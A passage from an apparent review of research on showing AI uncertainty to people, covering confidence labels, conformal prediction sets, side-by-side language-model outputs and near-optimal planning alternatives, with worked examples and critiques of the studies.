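The AI's estimate here is the middle of its range. A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. If they first guess $200,000, the AI's estimate is $300,000, and they revise their guess to $250,000, the weight is 0.5.

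People relied less on wider ranges, and the kind of uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance may have fallen faster with knowledge uncertainty, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Whether a person's first guess already lay inside the AI's range mattered more. People whose guess was inside the range changed it much less, presumably because they took the range as confirmation. A very wide range also contains many bad guesses, so being inside it can be weak evidence that a guess is good.

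In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. One group saw only the range, while the other also saw a rating of each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was about the same in both groups (0.48 and 0.45). In the group that saw the breakdown, the weight was 0.88 when both kinds were very low. When both were very high, it was 0.18, and more than half of the answers ignored the AI completely. Again, people treated the two kinds alike at every level. An exploratory analysis suggested that the breakdown made people reject more of the highly uncertain advice, although the evidence was clearer for aleatoric than for epistemic uncertainty.

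Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference when they had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI. People relied on the AI less when it showed either kind of uncertainty than when it showed none, but showing uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced reliance more than showing uncertainty from limits to the model's knowledge. Holstein and colleagues may have missed such a difference because they tested fewer people, though their first experiment hinted at a difference in the opposite direction. The tasks also differed, so the question remains open.

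If Asrzad and colleagues' result holds up, it is worrying, because it would mean that people discount the AI most when their own judgment is least likely to improve on it. When an outcome is random, people with the same facts as the AI can't predict it any better, so they gain nothing by relying on their own guess instead. The exception is when the outcome only seems random because the AI can't see something the person can, such as the view from a flat's window. When the AI lacks knowledge, a person may have what is missing. For example, a buyer who has followed the market for luxury flats for years should trust their own judgment more when the AI has seen few such flats.

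### Feelings about a display

Zhao and colleagues' participants gave the model better ratings for trust and reliability when they saw the violin plot, although the question marks seemed to do more to bring their behaviour into line with the model's uncertainty. (The evidence for the latter differed between the two groups.)

Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Uncertainty*, studied AI forecasts of whether a patient's memory problems would progress to Alzheimer's disease over two years. Green, blue and red showed the predicted diagnosis at each visit. In the binary version, a black strip appeared if uncertainty was high. In the continuous version, the colours also became darker and duller as uncertainty rose. The 37 participants in the first study, mostly graduate students, were more confident in their decisions with the binary version (8.7 out of 10, against 6.8) and trusted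 it more while deciding. But afterwards they rated the continuous version as more reliable (6.9 against 4.9), although some found its blurred colours vague.

Ten experts in brain imaging and dementia research also felt more confident with the binary version, but they trusted the continuous one more when uncertainty was high. After the task, they rated the trustworthiness of the continuous version at 8.2 out of 10, against 1.8 for the binary version. This gap may be exaggerated, because the experts seem to have divided points between the versions instead of rating each separately. On all four trust questions, the two averages add up to exactly ten and have identical spreads.

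The experts unknowingly judged each patient twice, once with each version, and gave a different answer about a third of the time. That is a large share for two displays of the same forecast, although the experts might have changed some answers anyway if they had seen the same version twice. The study compares trust and confidence, so it can't show which version led to more accurate readings.

An AI's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and about 5.6 when it was not. This is reasonable if the AI's certainty is accurate, but an overconfident AI can make its users overconfident too.

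Whether more trust is an improvement depends on how good the AI's advice is, but some researchers treat it as a success in itself. In *Trusting AI*, Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025) showed 147 people scenes from video games with and without the AI's uncertainty. They report that seeing the uncertainty increased trust for 58% of those with negative attitudes toward AI.

### Confidence labels on chatbot answers

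The largest experiment on this subject had 5,151 participants, all US adults who use AI at least monthly. Warren and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or how much of a blood pressure drug to take. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, one recommended watering the snake plant every day, and another gave a maximum drug dose about three times too high.

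Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a label ("high" or "low" confidence), a more prominent bubble with the same information, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons together with confident or doubtful wording. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again.

The researchers assigned high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right. Before learning which answers were right, people rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). They rated right answers above wrong ones by almost exactly the same amount (3.78 against 3.63), so confidence influenced people about as much as correctness did. Labels led to a little more trust than percentages, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred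 percentages.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression. Correctness had a very large effect. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

The experiment shows that a single confidence label has little effect on people who have had no chance to learn what it means. It doesn't show that confidence indicators are useless, because someone who already knows an answer is wrong learns nothing from a label about how likely it is to be right. Indicators could still help people decide which answers to check, or teach them over time when a chatbot is reliable. The experiment didn't test either use, since each participant saw only one answer and had nothing to decide.

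Trust also fell further when the chatbot had been highly confident. Warren and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for confident mistakes and suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution. But trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher, since high confidence had made a better first impression. Caution can also lead people to ignore right answers, as Fregosi and colleagues' participants did when those answers came with low confidence.

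In a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People were more likely to search online or look at the sources. Similarly, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence did little to predict whether people switched to its answer, and that explanations referring to evidence in the question had more influence.

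### Whether people understand the system better

Most of these experiments measured reliance, accuracy or trust. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, also looked at participants' mental models of the AI. They gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI with either no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts brought people's mental models closer to how the AI performed. The large amount did not make the AI seem more transparent, and the researchers recommend the moderate amount.

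In their statistical analysis, better mental models accounted for part of the improvement in appropriate reliance, while feeling that the AI was transparent did not. This supports the idea that uncertainty displays work by helping people learn when to believe a system. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the displays, so people who already reason carefully could have both formed better mental models and relied on the AI more appropriately.

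## Showing a set of possible answers instead of one

A doctor who sees "eczema, 55%" knows that the diagnosis is doubtful, but not which other conditions to consider. A prediction set lists several possible answers and includes the true one a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

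### How conformal prediction builds a set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor who assesses skin conditions from patients' photographs. Suppose an AI gives a probability to each of four conditions, and its developer wants sets that contain the right one 90% of the time. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

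1. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Here n is 99.
2. For each of these calibration cases, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the share of misses the developer will accept (10%), and the brackets mean "round up". This gives k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.
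4. For a new patient, the software scores every condition in the same way and lists those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the software lists every condition with a probability of at least 0.2. The table shows the result for three patients.

| Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Melanoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Eczema |
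| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Eczema, psoriasis |
| 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | All four |

The method works because a new patient's right answer also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, that score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right answer is in the set. This 90% chance doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a poor model gives low probabilities to many right answers, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

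The size of the set shows how difficult the case is for the model. When there are many possible answers, the set can be empty because none of them reaches the threshold. Developers often use more complex scores to make the sets smaller and their size more informative, but the steps are the same.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many patients and many possible sets of calibration cases. With a particular set of 99 cases, the true figure will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and using more cases reduces this error. If the patients change, for example because the clinic starts treating a different age group, the guarantee no longer holds.

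The guarantee also doesn't apply to each subgroup, so it can hide poor results for some of them. If a tenth of the patients are children, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of adults but only 45% of children and still reach 90% overall. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each group they name in advance, as *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) does for ten types of decision, but each group needs its own calibration cases.

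The guarantee also doesn't mean that the set for a particular patient has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer. No method can guarantee that for every case without assumptions about the data. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers still describe these sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

### An experiment with sets of equal coverage

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from sets whose size varies. They published their plan in advance and recruited 450 people for three tasks: recognising everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and identifying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as a company or a politician.

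In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often (92% to 98% of the time, depending on the task). They told participants this figure but did not show the model's probabilities or ranking. Everyone could choose any answer, including one outside the list, and learned the right answer after each question.

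The table shows how much accuracy improved, measured in standard deviations of people's scores.

| Task | Average size of conformal set | Three answers instead of no help | Conformal set instead of no help | Conformal set instead of three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

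In the emotions task, for example, people got 59.1% right with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The effect on speed was less consistent. People with conformal sets were clearly faster than both other groups in the names task. They were also fastest on average in the objects task, and people with no help were fastest in the emotions task, but neither difference was significant.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from sets with a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with less efficient sets, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of the same size, but fewer sets contained just one answer.

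This suggests a simpler explanation for the result, which is that a set with one answer reveals the model's first choice, while people who saw three unranked answers never learned it. People would have done better by copying that first choice than they did with either kind of list in the emotions task, where it was right 67% of the time, and in the names task. People with conformal sets did better than the model alone only in the objects task. The experiment shows that conformal sets are better than lists of three unranked answers, but it can't show whether they are better than one answer with a confidence figure.

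People shown conformal sets chose an answer from the set about as often as the sets contained the right one (95% against a stated 94% for objects, 92% against 92% for emotions). People shown three answers relied on the list slightly more than they should have. The match for conformal sets is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that people chose answers outside the set when the right one was missing from it. In the objects task, people shown conformal sets tended to do worse than people with no help on the kinds of object the model often got wrong, such as batteries and blankets.

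### Why the best use of a set is unclear

Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody can say in general what a person should do with a prediction set. If probabilities are calibrated and the person has no information that the model lacks, the best choice can be calculated from the probabilities and the harm each choice would do. Suppose one treatment does no harm if the patient has eczema but 10 units if they have psoriasis, while another does 4 units in either case. If the probability of eczema is 0.55 and that of psoriasis is 0.25, and we ignore the other two conditions, the first treatment is better because it does about 3.1 units of harm on average (10 × 0.25 / 0.80), less than the other's 4.

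A doctor who sees only "eczema, psoriasis" can't do this calculation, because the set doesn't show which condition is more likely. The doctor could assume the two are equally likely, which gives the first treatment an average harm of 5 units and makes the second treatment look better. Or they could combine the set with knowledge of how common each condition is.

Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible answers whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If a 95% set contains only the last two, a person might split 95% between them in proportion to those probabilities, giving about 63% and 32%, and leave 5% for the first. This seemingly reasonable split treats 95% as the chance that this particular set contains the right answer, which isn't guaranteed. An ideal user would need to know how often each answer is right when this exact set appears. With 20 possible answers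 there are over a million possible sets, so nobody could learn this from experience.

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and others that someone who knows only the coverage, and wants the best guarantee against bad outcomes, should choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. In the example, this is the second treatment, with a worst case of 4 units instead of 10. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends this work to decisions in which the outcome depends on the action, so each possible treatment has its own set of likely results.

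A cautious doctor might object to the rule because it ignores everything outside the set. In the example, the set excluded melanoma, which had a probability of 5%, although it is the condition a doctor would least want to miss. The standard method counts every missed answer equally, however serious it is.

The software calculates the set from the model's probabilities, so an ideal user who already has the probabilities gains nothing from the set. Sets can still help in practice because real probabilities are often wrong and real users are not ideal. Calibrating the probabilities of many possible answers takes a lot of data, while a conformal set needs only one threshold. A short list can also save a busy doctor from considering every possible condition. Hullman and colleagues accept that the lack of a single best strategy is no reason to avoid sets, since people may not use probabilities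 ideally either.

### Sets compared with probabilities

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made the comparison that Cresswell and colleagues left out. They asked 600 people to label photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. People saw either no prediction, the model's first choice with its probability, its ten most likely labels with their probabilities, or a 95% conformal set. Each person labelled 4 ordinary photographs and 12 corrupted with effects such as blur, snow or frost.

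People were less accurate with conformal sets than with the labels and probabilities on ordinary photographs, but the sets had some advantage on corrupted ones, especially when the sets were small. This fits the theory, since the model's probabilities were well calibrated for ordinary photographs but not for corrupted ones. On the hardest corrupted photographs, the ten most likely labels included the right one only 20% of the time. The conformal sets included it 90% of the time, but they contained 91 labels on average.

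The guarantee did not formally apply to the corrupted photographs, because the calibration photographs were ordinary ones. The sets happened to remain reliable on the images in the experiment, but Zhang and colleagues found coverage of around 80% on other selections of corrupted images, so a designer can't count on sets remaining reliable when conditions change.

Some participants decided on a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set first and looked for a match in the photograph. When asked how much they would pay to keep their display for another round, participants offered roughly the same amount for all three kinds of prediction.

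### Making people choose from the set

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that requires people to pick an answer from the set, rather than letting them decide when to go outside it. They then don't need to know when to trust the AI, so an improvement in their decisions is not evidence that they understand it better. The designer has to balance two kinds of error, because smaller sets leave out the right answer more often and larger sets make it harder to pick.

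*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested sets of possible answers with 2,751 people, who identified objects from 16 categories in noisy images. Some had to choose from the set, while others could also select "Other" and give a different answer. People working alone were right 76% of the time and the model 84.8% of the time. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could answer outside it, at every set size worth considering for use.

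The researchers explain this by looking at people who were free to answer outside the set. There were fewer cases in which the person found a right answer missing from the set than cases in which the person missed a right answer that was in it. But the second count overstates the benefit of restriction because it includes people who picked a wrong answer from inside the set, which restriction doesn't prevent, so the direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

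The same approach can work for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI scored every burning square, and people could choose only from those that scored close to the best. These sets have no coverage guarantee, because the designer decides how close to the best a score must be.

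At the best setting, people did 29.65% better than people playing without help, on a score based on how many squares caught fire. They also did 2.31% better than the AI playing alone, even though the AI was much better than unaided people. The second result is less certain because the researchers picked the best setting from dozens of candidates using the same games, so luck may have enlarged such a small margin.

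### When restriction does harm

Restricting people to the set does harm when they would have found the right answer alone but can't choose it because the set leaves it out. Suppose doctors make 1,000 diagnoses, the set omits the right one in 50 of them, and the doctors alone would have been right in 20 of those 50. The harm rate is then 2%. If the set also corrects 100 other diagnoses, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, but the system still causes 20 patients to be misdiagnosed.

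Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez measured this on the same kind of noisy images in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). Every setting that restricted people's choices did some harm, and the most accurate settings harmed more than 1% of decisions. They describe a way to keep average harm below a limit the designer chooses. The method needs only a sample of cases with the right answers and the answers people gave without help, so a hospital could estimate the harm before using the system on any patient. The estimate assumes that removing wrong answers from a set never makes a person more likely to miss the right one. This is plausible, but no experiment can check it for individual decisions.

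In both the image experiment and the fire game, the AI was better than unaided people and had the same information. Restricting people to the set is most likely to help under these conditions, because they rarely have a good reason to overrule the AI. A doctor may have a good reason if she knows something that isn't in the records. Restriction is also riskier when conditions change. If a new camera makes the skin model leave the correct diagnosis out of the set more often, doctors who must choose from the set will get all of those cases wrong, while those who can go outside it may still get some right.

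## Showing many outputs of a language model side by side

A prediction set works when the possible answers form a fixed list, such as four skin conditions. There is no such list of the stories a chatbot could write, but software can send the same prompt to the model 20 or 100 times and display the replies together, so a person can see what the model usually writes and how much its replies vary.

### What a single reply hides

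A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each reply is therefore one sample from a huge distribution of possible replies.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. At 0.1, the software almost never picks the second token.

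Someone who reads only one reply can miss how often language models reuse the same details. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five simple prompts such as "Write a story". The invented name Elara appeared in 13.1% of the stories, the name Elias in 26.5%, and a lighthouse in 51.2%. Elara was almost absent from a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Someone who reads a single story about Elara will probably think the name is original. A random sample of 20 of the stories would include at least two with the name about 76% of the time.

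Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure this repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

chance = Σ c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of characters, c is the number who have a particular name, and the sum runs over all names. If 20 out of 100 characters are called Elara and the others all have different names, the chance is 380 / 9,900, or about 3.8%. Across the 20 models they tested, the average was 7.3%.

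When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried giving lists of names to avoid for many stories, other names became common instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A writer who notices the problem might try such a list and, reading only the next story, would see no Elara and probably conclude that the list had worked.

Single replies are just as misleading when someone rewords a prompt. In one example from *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), Google's Gemini described the clothes in a photograph as not really matching. When asked instead whether the clothes went well together, it described them as a fairly standard combination. With only one reply to each question, nobody can tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

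People draw conclusions about a prompt from a single output. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zamfirescu-Pereira and others in which people stopped improving a prompt after it worked once, or gave up on a promising one after it failed once.

### Lists, highlighting and alignment

The simplest display is a plain list. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight people who build or study systems based on language models. All of them read replies by hand, many in spreadsheets, and one start-up founder had printed out a thousand. Lists keep every detail, but readers have to remember a reply they read 20 replies ago to compare it with the current one.

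Gero and colleagues built a tool for reading tens to hundreds of replies, a range they call the "mesoscale". It can lay the replies out in a grid, for example with a column for each model. It can also highlight passages that several replies share word for word, and the five words that most distinguish each reply from the rest.

Replies often make the same point in different words, so the tool also aligns sentences by position. It starts with every sentence in its own group and goes through all pairs of sentences, beginning with the pair that shares the most words. It merges two groups if the paired sentences are similar enough and appear at about the same point in their replies. At least 70% of the sentences in the merged group must also come from different replies. For example, ten explanations of how a light bulb works might each have a sentence near the middle about the gas inside, and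 these would form one group.

The tool can give each group its own colour in the grid, or it can list each group's sentences under one another, greying out words that repeat the line above. The list makes small differences easy to see but removes the context the sentences had in the original replies. A user who was studying how people might confuse two trademarks needed that context to understand the sentences.

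The researchers compared their tool with a plain list in an experiment with 24 graduate students. In one task, the students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The tool made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the edited email, probably because nine emails take only a few minutes to read.

In the other task, the students looked at 25 replies from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 and wrote down as many differences between the models as they could. They listed significantly more with the tool. They also worked longer with it (9.7 minutes on average, against 8.8), and people who spent more time found more differences, so the tool may have helped partly by keeping them interested. The researchers counted the differences but did not score whether they were true. With only 25 replies per model, some could have been chance patterns, which people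 often report when they explore charts.

### Clusters

Software can also convert each reply into an embedding and plot the replies as points, with similar replies close together. This works for thousands of replies, but the plot can show more or fewer kinds of reply than there are.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the replies formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Two-dimensional plots of the replies captured only 25–41% of the variation between embeddings, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 dimensions. The number of clusters found in the full embeddings varied by algorithm, ranging from 4 to 52 per topic.

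When a language model labelled what each reply compared time to, 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. Sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers. The replies had one dominant idea and many rarer ones. If the rarer ideas already appear without special instructions, a better prompt may be enough to get more variety. However, many of them came from five models that tended to give several metaphors in one reply. Among replies with only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

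### How GROVE merges replies into a graph

A cluster plot replaces the text with dots. GROVE, the tool that Reif and colleagues built, keeps the words and merges the replies into one graph:

1. **Make a chain for each reply.** The software splits the reply into words and links each word to the next. Users can choose phrases or sentences instead.
2. **Merge similar words.** The software compares words from different replies and combines two of them into one node if their score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. The score is their similarity in meaning minus 1/20 for each position that separates them. If two words have a similarity of 0.8 but are third and eleventh in their replies, they score 0.8 − 8/20 = 0.4 and stay separate. For words such as "the", the software compares the neighbouring words instead. It skips any merge that would create a loop.
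3. **Shorten the graph.** Where several words follow one another without a branch, the software combines them into one node.
4. **Draw the replies.** Each reply becomes a continuous line from left to right through its nodes. The more replies contain a node, the larger it is.

GROVE draws a continuous line through the words of each reply, so that readers don't mistakenly combine parts of different replies. For example, if the replies are "Elara studied plants", "Elara studied stars" and "Thorne studied stars", all three lines pass through "studied". A reader who looked only at the links between words could also trace "Thorne studied plants", which is not one of the replies.

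When the researchers asked a model for biographies of made-up historical figures, the graph had a large node for "Elara" and showed that most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern. Users can fade out rare words, select a node to see only the replies that contain it, or open the original replies as a list.

### Three experiments with graphs and lists

Reif and colleagues tested the graph against a plain list in three experiments. Participants pretended to be designers of a fantasy game and looked at descriptions of monsters and places. Everyone used both displays, with different descriptions in each.

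In the first experiment, participants saw two sets of replies to the same prompt and judged which set was more diverse. In the second, they answered questions about 20 replies to one prompt, such as which name appeared most often. In the third, they saw 20 replies to each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

| Task | People in the paired analysis | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
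|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which set is more diverse | 36 of 47 | Graph | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Understand one set | 26 of 44 | List | 0.057 (0.015 to 0.098) |
| Compare two prompts | 40 of 40 | List | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) |

The graph raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in the first task, while the list was better by about 6 and 10 points in the other two. Readers can see at a glance from a graph how much the replies branch, but they have to follow individual lines to count how often a name appears or check a detail.

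The paired analysis left out 11 people in the first experiment and 18 in the second because they ran out of time on one of the displays. If most of them ran out of time with the graph, leaving out the people who struggled with it most makes the graph look better than it is.

The result on diversity also depends on what the researchers counted as diverse. They treated the set generated at the higher temperature as the more diverse one, but the two temperatures differed by only 0.1, so that set could have been less varied by chance. A higher temperature can also change the wording without changing the ideas. When the researchers asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus in slightly different words. The graph branches wherever the wording differs, so it may be better suited to this test than to judging whether a set of stories has many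 different plots.

In all three experiments, people said the graph gave them a better understanding of the range of replies, even though they were more accurate with the list in two of them. About 80% liked the idea of combining the two displays, but none of the experiments tested this. The right answers in the second and third experiments came from the replies on the screen, so those experiments mainly measured how well people read a display. People didn't have to predict what the model would write next in any of the experiments.

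### Trust in one reply and in several

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether seeing a model give different answers to the same question makes people trust it less or stop thinking of it as a person. Each of the 19 participants, recruited at a university, considered one question with the help of a single reply from GPT-4, ten replies, and ten replies with similar sentences highlighted. The number of replies and the highlighting had no significant effect on trust, on how person-like the system seemed, or on how demanding the task felt.

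This study's measurements don't support the claim that a single reply fosters undue trust, although Reif and colleagues cite the study as evidence for it. The measurements don't rule the claim out either, because the group was small and most participants had little tendency to see machines as person-like.

The interviews suggest that people interpret variation in opposite ways. One participant concluded from conflicting answers that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", while another thought differing replies showed that it knew a lot. One called the replies "word salad", and another found their variety very lifelike. If these reactions are common, they could cancel out when averaged across participants.

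Agreement between replies reassured several participants, and one said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check it on Google. But a model can repeat the same mistake. One question was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In one set of ten replies, eight began by naming Keira, although the puzzle says she is the oldest in her family.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly agreement among AI outputs influences people. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages that each answered either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany (wrong). Of the 16 people who first answered correctly and then saw two or three passages that all answered Germany, 15 switched to Germany. When only two of three passages answered Germany,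 11 of 16 switched.

People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. They also answered more questions about the text correctly in an analysis that accounted for factors such as how many of the passages were correct, perhaps because the conflict made them read more carefully. This benefit was clear with two passages but not with three, so showing more passages isn't always better.

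Differences between replies are especially useful to people who can't check an answer themselves. Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of images. They flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image when given one description, 2.24 when given a list of nine descriptions from three models, and 2.62 when given a merged text that noted the disagreements. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with one description to 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the merged text.

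Most of the extra flags were justified. Excluding matters of opinion, about 80% of the claims people flagged in the list and about 88% of those they flagged in the merged text were wrong or speculative. However, nine descriptions usually contain more errors than one, so people had more to find. The researchers also chose images that were hard to describe. With easier images, the same display might mostly reveal harmless differences in wording.

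### Unreadable graphs and missing replies

GROVE works best on short replies with a similar structure, such as translations of the same line of a poem, where the paths in the graph split at a few words and then rejoin. Long replies that differ from the start share few nodes. When Reif and colleagues graphed replies to "tell me a story about Seattle" at a temperature of 1, the graph was a tangle that showed only that the stories were different.

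Adding replies can make this worse. A bar chart of how often each name occurs becomes more stable as the sample grows, but GROVE adds another line for every reply. Counting features is more practical for thousands of replies, as in the earlier comparison of Grok-4 with other models. Gero and colleagues' highlighting has similar limits. It marked nothing in a set of varied poems, and it marked so much in some sets of very similar replies that the groups were hard to tell apart.

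Even a perfectly readable display can show only the replies that the software collected. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent replies all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

One of Gero and colleagues' users, who wanted to build a prompt into a web application, found that it failed in one of 50 replies. If the true failure rate is 2%, a set of 20 replies has a 67% chance of containing no failures, and a set of 50 still has a 36% chance. It takes 149 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, it takes 2,995, far more than anyone would read side by side.

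One failure in 50 replies is consistent with true failure rates from about 0.05% to 11%. Collecting more replies to the same prompt also won't reveal a failure that only other prompts trigger. For this reason, Kempf and colleagues' searches missed one model's assumption that its user was a woman.

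## Showing other plans and models that are nearly as good as the best

Planning software calculates which plan costs least, so unlike a chatbot, it usually returns the same answer every time. Other plans may cost almost the same and look completely different, but someone who sees only the cheapest one can't tell whether such plans exist.

The plan with the lowest cost in a model may not be the best one to carry out. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), Brill, Chang and Hopkins point out that some important issues in public planning are left out of the mathematical model, because they are hard to quantify or decision makers haven't mentioned them. A plan that costs slightly more may do much better on those issues. Brill and colleagues therefore wanted software to produce a few plans that all meet the modelled goals but differ greatly in what people would build.

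### Plans within a margin of the cheapest

Suppose a town needs 100 units of energy. Wind costs 10 per unit and solar costs 10.3.

| Wind | Solar | Total cost | Above the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 70 | 30 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 1,015 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 1,030 | 3% |

Software that minimises cost returns "all wind". If residents object to turbines on the nearest hill, avoiding them would add at most 3% to the cost, but a councillor who sees only this answer might assume it would be expensive. The answer is also sensitive to the cost of wind, since all solar would be cheapest if wind cost 10.4.

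A plan x is near-optimal if it meets all the requirements of the original problem and

cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × v*

where v* is the lowest possible cost and ε is a margin that the planners choose. With a margin of 3%, the town can spend 1,030, so every mix qualifies. With a margin of 1% it can spend 1,010. Each unit of solar that replaces a unit of wind adds 0.3, so the town can then have at most about 33 units of solar.

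### Hop, Skip and Jump

Methods for finding such plans are known as modelling to generate alternatives. Brill and colleagues called theirs Hop, Skip and Jump. DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, describe it in six steps:

1. Find the best plan.
2. Add a margin to its cost.
3. Make the result an upper limit on the cost of any new plan.
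4. Replace the goal of minimising cost with a new one, which is to use as little as possible of whatever the earlier plans used.
5. Solve the problem again, and repeat from step 4.
6. Stop when the plans no longer change much.

The new goal in step 4 is to minimise

p = Σ xₖ

where the sum runs over every decision that was above zero in an earlier plan. In the town, the first plan uses only wind, so the software next minimises wind while keeping the cost at or below 1,030. It finds the all-solar plan. Now both sources have appeared, so the software minimises their sum. Every plan that supplies exactly 100 units has the same sum, and the search has nothing left to aim for.

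The procedure has found the two most different plans with very little calculation. But neither combines wind and solar, so a councillor who saw only these two might think the town had to choose one or the other.

### Mapping the whole region

Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, describe a method that maps all the near-optimal plans and measures how much it could still be missing. It relies on the problem being convex, which means that any mix of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. The method works as follows:

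1. The software starts with an inner region, made up of the near-optimal plans it already knows and all mixes of them. It also sets an outer region that is certain to contain every near-optimal plan, using known limits such as the maximum capacity of each technology.
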